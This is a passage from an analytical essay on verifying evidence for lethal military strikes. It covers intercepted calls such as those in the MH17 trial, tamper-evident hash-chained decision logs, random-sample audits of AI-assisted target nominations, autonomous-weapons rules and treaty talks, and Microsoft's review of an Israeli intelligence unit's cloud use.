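Hamas called the recording a fabrication. According to Mediaite's *Channel 4 Reporter Challenges ‘Confusing’ Gaza Blast Claims*, two Arab journalists told Channel 4 News that the accents, syntax and tone were not credible. Earshot, a non-profit that analyses audio, found that someone had used editing software to combine two separately recorded voices. It could not say that the dialogue was fake, but it thought the editing disqualified the clip as credible evidence, according to Soch Fact Check. The editing could be innocent, since an interception system may record the two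 ends of a call on separate tracks. The original tracks, with their timings, would show whether the editor had only mixed them or had also moved sentences around.

In December 2023, a Palestinian human rights activist told +972 Magazine and Local Call that one of the voices on the recording was his. He said he was having a harmless conversation with a friend and had never belonged to Hamas. If he is right, the army misidentified him, and critics who thought actors had performed the whole conversation were wrong about at least his half of it.

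The recording would be weak evidence of what caused the explosion even if it were unedited and both men belonged to Hamas. Unless one of them had seen the launch, they were repeating what they had heard. Many people in Gaza must have discussed the explosion that night, and an analyst searching an archive of their calls could probably find someone blaming a misfired rocket, whether or not a rocket was the cause.

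Investigators disagree about the physical evidence. IBTimes UK's *Hamas Operatives Discuss Hospital Strike In IDF Recording* reports that the army argued an Israeli air strike would have left a crater and showed footage without one. Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat confirmed to Skalický in *Bellingcat's analyst* that there was a crater, but could not tell whether a rocket had made it. Many news organisations, some of which had done their own investigations, considered a misfire likely. In February 2024, the London research group Forensic Architecture concluded that a flash in the sky, which Israel had presented as the failing rocket, was related to an Israeli interceptor. This finding removes one piece of evidence for a misfire but does not establish what hit the hospital.

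### The survivors of the boat strike

Officials can also cite a communication without releasing a recording of it. On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked an alleged drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean. A second strike killed two survivors who were clinging to the capsized boat. According to *Survivors clinging to capsized boat didn’t radio for backup*, a CNN report by Lillis, Bertrand and Britzky, defence officials had been responding to accusations of a war crime since September. They argued in part that the two men were legitimate targets because they appeared to be using a radio.

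Admiral Frank Bradley, who oversaw the operation, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 4 December. He told them that the men did not appear to have a radio or other communications device, according to three people with direct knowledge of the briefings. Raw Story, relaying CNN's reporting, adds that Bradley and his colleagues had debated what to do for more than 40 minutes, and that he said he ordered the second strike to destroy what was left of the boat.

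If these accounts are accurate, the radio was not Bradley's reason for the strike and probably did not exist. The officials who mentioned it may have been repeating an early report in good faith. There is no public transcript, so the evidence against the claim is also anonymous. It is still fairly strong, because Bradley had no obvious interest in discrediting a defence of his own decision.

The wording of the defence also varied. The Independent's *Admiral says two survivors on ‘narco boat’ hit with second strike* reports that officials argued the people aboard "could have called" other traffickers for backup. This claim concerns only what the men might have done, and almost anyone with a phone could do the same. Even a real transmission would have needed translating and interpreting before anyone could treat it as hostile, because people on a sinking boat may also call for rescue.

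Bradley's account does not settle whether the strike was lawful. Senator Tom Cotton called the strikes "entirely lawful". Bradley also denied that Hegseth had given an order to "kill them all", according to *Navy admiral tells lawmakers there was no 'kill all' order from Hegseth* (Groves and Mascaro, 2025).

### How a court tested the MH17 calls

On 17 July 2014, a Buk anti-aircraft missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. A Dutch court tried four members of a Russian-backed separatist force for the killings, and intercepted calls were an important part of the evidence.

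The recordings of those calls came from Ukraine's security service, the SBU, which was at war with the separatists and had been recording their phones. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of telecommunications*, the SBU ordered its staff after the crash to listen to all recordings that might be relevant, and it published some of them that evening. Because one side in a war had found the calls by searching its recordings after the event, they deserved as much suspicion as any others in this section.

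The intercepted conversations about MH17 turned out to be much stronger evidence because of what the speakers said and how much of it investigators could check. On the morning of 17 July 2014, hours before the crash, separatists discussed a Buk on its way to "Pervomaiske". The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) describes how the phones of the people escorting the launcher moved along the same route as the launcher. Photographs and videos show the launcher on a trailer behind a white Volvo lorry, and images from the next morning show it with one missile missing.

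One defendant, Oleg Pulatov, claimed that he and the others had made up the Buk in their phone calls to deceive the Ukrainians. People who suspect an enemy is listening may well do this, so investigators should consider the possibility with any intercept. The judges rejected Pulatov's claim because a real launcher had driven to Pervomaiskyi and fired a missile. Some defendants had also suggested outside court that someone had faked the evidence. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have faked so much material of so many kinds so quickly without leaving a trace. In its May 2022 reply to the defence, the Dutch Public Prosecution Service noted that Pulatov's own lawyers saw no reason to doubt that the calls were authentic.

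The judges also did not accept findings merely because of who presented them. They gave no weight to calculations by Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, because other experts could not reproduce them. They also criticised the prosecution for putting its evidence online during the trial without mentioning the defence's detailed objections. Armies usually do much the same when they release recordings to the press, with no judge there to object.

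Although the calls were authentic, the court could not establish who had ordered the launch or why. It believed that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military plane. The calls proved that Pulatov had met the men escorting the launcher, but not what they had said. The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) records that the judges acquitted him and sentenced the other three men to life imprisonment.

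### Checks for an intercept

The investigators and judges in the MH17 case used methods that anyone with access to the material could apply to an intercept offered in defence of a killing:

1. Have forensic experts from outside the conflict examine the recording for edits. They need the original, since a clip posted online may have lost the traces.
2. Identify the speakers independently. The MH17 investigators asked participants whether they recognised their own voices and asked witnesses about the others.
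3. Confirm the time and the phone numbers from records that the intelligence service does not control. For international calls, investigators compared Ukraine's data with data from phone companies in other countries.
4. Work out where the phones were, but not from phone masts alone. Both sides in the trial agreed that mast data cannot prove a phone's exact location.
5. Listen to the other calls on the same line and to the other person's calls. The prosecutors treated an incriminating call as a starting point for this work.
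6. Let people outside the interested service search the wider collection. Investigators from countries other than Ukraine selected most of the calls that the international team analysed.
7. Compare what the speakers said with events that left other traces, such as the launcher's journey.

An eighth check, based on the Gulf of Tonkin incident, is to have a second translator work from the original words without seeing the first translation. A second translation would probably have exposed the difference between "comrades" and "ships" on the day of the incident.

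All eight checks concern what the speakers said and did. The MH17 judges needed little more, because they used the calls to find out who had taken part in an attack. An investigator who wants to know why an officer approved a strike also needs a record of when somebody first listened to the call and whether that person told the officer about it before he decided.

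## Records and audits: what must be kept and who may see it

An investigator can find out when someone first listened to a call, whether a warning appeared on a screen, or whether a colleague objected only if a person or a machine recorded it at the time. Armies already store much of this material to run operations. To let a later reader see what evidence was available when an officer approved an attack, the army also has to preserve the file as it stood at that moment.

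### What to keep

| What to keep | What a later reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each data source, with the dates when staff collected and last checked it | Whether the intelligence was still current |
| The databases that staff searched, including searches that found nothing | Where they looked and where they did not |
| Model version, threshold and a frozen copy of the input | Whether the system gives the same score again |
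| A copy of what the screen displayed | Which warnings the officer could have seen |
| When the officer opened the file, what he opened in it and when he approved | The most time he can have spent on this file |
| Who nominated, reviewed and approved the target, and who set the threshold | Who could have stopped the attack or changed the method |
| Objections, and the replies to them | Whether anyone raised a doubt, and who heard it |
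| Evidence that the target was civilian | What the officer had to weigh against the score |
| Searches made after the strike, in a separate file | Which reasons came later |

Records need dates because a target's status can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for talks on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An entry that correctly listed the bus as "military transport" could get civilian passengers killed if someone relied on it after the soldiers had left.

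The list of databases an officer could search is easy to overlook. At Minab, an analyst's note about changes at the site was in a system with no link to the main targeting database, so a record of the officer's sources would not have included it. That list would at least have let an auditor see the gap before the war.

### A log that reveals tampering

An army that edits its records after a strike can make a reason it found later appear to predate the strike. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

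In the invented example, where a man scores 87 at 09:00 and an officer approves the strike at 09:02, the log would work like this:

1. The software writes the 09:00 entry and computes its hash.
2. At 09:02 it writes the approval, adds the hash of the 09:00 entry and hashes the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so that each hash depends on everything before it.
4. At intervals it sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as a court registry, which notes the time of arrival.
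5. An investigator later recomputes all the hashes and compares them with the registry's copies.

In symbols, the hash of entry i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function.

Suppose someone adds the call about rifles to the log the next day, backdated to 08:55. This changes every later hash, but the army owns the computer and could recompute the whole chain in seconds, leaving a log with no internal contradiction. It could not change the hash that the registry received the previous morning, and without that outside copy the chain offers little protection against the people who run it.

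A hash shows only that the log entries existed by the time the registry received it. If it arrives at 10:00, 50 minutes after the missile hit, someone could have rewritten the log in between. To prove that a reason was on file before the strike, the system would have to send a hash at the moment of approval. Sending 64 characters takes very little time and need not reveal anything about the target, as long as the software adds random digits to each entry before hashing it. Without them, an outsider who guessed the wording could hash the guess and see whether it matched.

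A log that passes this test has kept its order and contents since the last outside copy, but it may still contain false entries. An entry of the kind alleged after the Baghuz strike would pass every check if someone typed it at the time. The chain also cannot reveal that an entry was never made, although auditors could look for missing entries by numbering the strikes and comparing them with the count of missiles fired. A hash cannot restore a record that the army has destroyed, but destroying the original would achieve little if the registry also held an encrypted copy.

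### Auditing a random sample

A sound log of one strike still leaves open how often the system and its users are wrong. An audit can estimate that from a random sample of nominations:

1. The army closes the list of all nominations for a period, including those that officers rejected.
2. An outside party draws the sample, so that staff cannot choose or tidy up the files in advance.
3. Auditors establish what each person or place really was, from evidence that the system did not use.
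4. They count the errors and calculate how far chance could have moved the result.

Suppose 10 of 100 nominations turn out to be wrong. A common method for the fourth step, the Wilson interval, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where n is the sample size, p the share that was wrong and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With these numbers the interval runs from about 6 to 17 per cent. If auditors repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. On a list of 1,000 targets, this one is compatible with roughly 60 mistakes or 170.

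Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly.

| Nominations checked | Found wrong | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6–17% |
| 400 | 40 | 7–13% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8–12% |

Random samples often miss rare mistakes. If 3 of 1,000 targets are civilian sites with outdated labels, a sample of 100 has only a 27 per cent chance of including any of them. A commander could receive an audit that found no errors while a school was still on the target list. Staff would do better to check every building, since a recent satellite image may be enough, and use sampling for checks that take longer.

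The third step, checking whether each nomination was right, is the hardest. Suppose 30 of 100 nominations are wrong, but the auditors rely on the same phone records and informants that produced the nominations, and so catch only three of the mistakes. They report an error rate of 3 per cent, with an interval from 1 to about 8 per cent, far below the true 30. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the auditors' own mistakes, so checking 1,000 nominations would only narrow it around the wrong rate. Israeli staff who tested Lavender against the army's own files may have had this problem.

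Independent evidence could come from arrests, site visits, hospital and employment records, or people who knew the person, though some of it is unavailable in a war. Auditors can still measure how many errors they miss by having someone else secretly add files on people who are definitely civilians. If they catch only 5 of 50 such files, a reported error rate of 3 per cent suggests a true rate of about 30 per cent. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

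Auditors can check the procedure without knowing who the targets were. They can count how many officers opened a source other than the score, or how many approved a target despite evidence in the file that he was a civilian. These counts don't measure how many targets were civilians, but they are directly relevant to the duty to verify, and the army cannot distort them by how it labels the dead. It also makes sense to audit nominations before anyone acts on them, because staff can still take a wrongly nominated man off the list.

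### What the rules require

Few published rules require anything this specific. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required an interface with "traceable feedback on system status". This feedback was meant to help an operator during an engagement and created no record for a later investigator.

The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is closer to an audit rule, because it calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), director of studies at the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that this language is new and follows the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles, adopted in 2020, is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff understand how the technology works and can audit its methods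 and data.

The requirement is only that designers provide "appropriate" versions of these features, in proportion to what could go wrong. It applies to how they build a system, so an army could build an auditable one and never audit it. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive covers weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones such as remotely operated armed drones, and calls it an inadequate response to legal and accountability concerns. Software that only recommends targets does not fit easily into the category of weapon systems.

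The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, covers decision-support systems. It is not legally binding, but it asks states to make their methods, data sources and documentation auditable by their own defence personnel. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar principle in 2022, that the relevant people should have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. It followed this in 2024 with JSP 936, a directive for project teams.

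In all these documents, the people entitled to understand or audit the system work for the organisation that uses it. The term "relevant personnel" does not cover newspapers or the families of the dead. Outsiders see an internal auditor's findings only if the army publishes them.

The Pentagon's December 2023 instruction on civilian harm made assessing and responding to reports of civilian deaths a standing task for military commands. This work requires staff, but by the time of the Minab strike, Hegseth's cuts had left Central Command's team with one person.

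### The weapons convention talks

A treaty could oblige armies to keep records regardless of their own policies. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

The drafts would not have covered the systems behind most of the disputed killings. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the convention's expert group, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Officers approved the targets that Lavender and Maven suggested, so neither system would qualify. For weapons that do qualify, the draft says states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken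 the law. It says only that states "should" take measures against automation bias, and it does not require them to log individual decisions.

Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports that participants in January 2026 complained that agreed language on traceability had been dropped from the text. By July the draft report included such language again. According to the ICRC, one paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how autonomous weapons operate. The ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Those limits would remove many disputes about who a dead person was, because no autonomous weapon could lawfully have selected that person as a target.

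The expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls that report heavily watered down. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three "negotiate"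 had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Campaigners also blame the United States, but Løvold reports only Russian objections from that night.

The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity, and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

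Whether the instrument will contain a duty to keep records therefore remains open until at least 2028. If states keep the December definition, even a strong duty would not cover software that recommends a target for a human to approve.

### What Microsoft could see

A company that rents computers to an army also keeps its own records, which the army cannot edit. Microsoft's review of how Israel's Unit 8200 used its cloud is a rare test of how much such records can show.

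In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It also said that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. After the Guardian reported on the archive of calls that August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate what it called "additional and precise allegations".

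On 25 September Microsoft's president, Smith, told staff what the second review had found so far. According to his *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the reviewers read financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages. They did not open anything the Israeli ministry had stored, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. They still found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands.

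The outcome in September differed from May's partly because the reviewers now knew what to look for. The Guardian also had sources outside the company with information that, as Smith acknowledged, Microsoft could not obtain itself. The May statement was accurate about what the company had found, but reviewers who cannot open the files are likely to find no evidence of harm whether or not there was any, so the result was very weak evidence that there was none.

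The second review also could not determine whether the unit searched a man's calls after his death to justify killing him. Billing records can show how much data a customer stores, where it is stored, and which services process it. They might also show a surge in transcription after an air strike. But analysts also listen to calls after a strike to find out whom it hit, so a surge could reflect damage assessment rather than a search for justification. To distinguish between the two, an investigator needs the search terms and times, which are in the unit's own logs if anyone kept them.

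Microsoft was only checking whether the customer had broken its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, and continued its other work for the ministry, such as cybersecurity. In a joint letter, the digital rights group Access Now and other organisations complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

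The final account, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, leaves the findings unchanged. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been within the terms, but the summary does not include the ministry's answer. The company promises closer checks before national security contracts, periodic policy reviews, clearer guidance and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. It is also looking at how it manages security clearances in some countries, which may be significant because it had reportedly investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the summary does not mention the departure of the subsidiary's head and several other managers.

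A supplier may uphold its principles by cutting off a customer but still leave investigators worse off. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon and the army did not respond to the newspaper. Smith's message and the final summary do not mention preserving the usage records for a court. A supplier could preserve them without reading any calls, and they might be the only records that the army had no chance to alter.

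### Time, secrecy and defensive paperwork

Officers have reasonable objections to this record-keeping, most obviously that it takes time. A patrol under fire cannot fill in a form, and even two minutes of typing per target comes to more than 33 hours for a list of 1,000.

Nobody has to type most of a decision record, however, because software already has the model version, the threshold, the contents of the screen and the times. In 1988 the Vincennes recorded radar tracks and many button presses on tape while its crew was fighting a battle. A person has to add the reason for the strike, any objection and any contrary evidence, which an officer with a day to decide can do. For a patrol in danger, the automatic record and the radio traffic may have to be enough at first, with a written account added soon afterwards and dated when it was actually written.

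Secrecy is a harder problem. A complete record may name an informant or reveal which phones the army can hear. Even a list of contrary evidence could reveal to an enemy what the army knows. The army could seal the record and deposit only its hash with an outside body. If a court or a later government opens the record, anyone can then use the hash to check that it is the original.

Engineers can also arrange the hashes as a tree, combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. To prove that one entry out of 1,000 belongs to the sealed set, the army then has to reveal only that entry and about ten hashes, and the other 999 entries stay secret. This suits a court that needs one document, but it can also help a spokesperson disclose evidence selectively, for example by proving that an entry about rifles is genuine without mentioning one about a bakery.

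Reviewers from outside the army, who are cleared to see secret material and do not answer to the force they inspect, therefore have to read the rest. Britain has a version of this for surveillance, where a commissioner who has held high judicial office oversees how the intelligence agencies use their powers and publishes an annual report. Without exposing an informant, a reviewer of strikes could publish how many files lacked a second source, or state that the reason given to the press does not appear in the file before a certain date.

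The public would have to trust such a reviewer's findings, so the terms of appointment matter a great deal. A reviewer whom the defence minister can dismiss, or who sees only the files the army selects, offers little more assurance than a spokesperson. The power to draw files at random is probably worth more than many other powers. It would also give the official investigations that human rights courts require a better starting point than an officer's memory.

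Defensive paperwork is the complaint that more rules are least likely to fix. People who expect to answer for a record write it to protect themselves. An officer may paste "considered all available sources" into every file, or have a language model write a paragraph that sounds careful. Junior staff may keep a doubt to themselves if it will be permanently logged under their name. Commanders may settle difficult cases by phone because the chat is recorded. The army would then know less about its own decisions, even though it kept more records.

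Auditors can catch some false entries by comparing what officers wrote with what they did. If an officer wrote that he reviewed all sources but, according to the log, opened only one page, the entry is false. A few such findings would make stock claims like this risky to use. Silence about doubts needs a different remedy. An army could promise not to punish officers for honest mistakes they have recorded, while keeping the right to punish those who falsify a record or ignore a clear warning. Relatives of those killed may think this too generous, but it gives an officer who has just realised his mistake a reason to write it down before anyone comes up with a justification for it.
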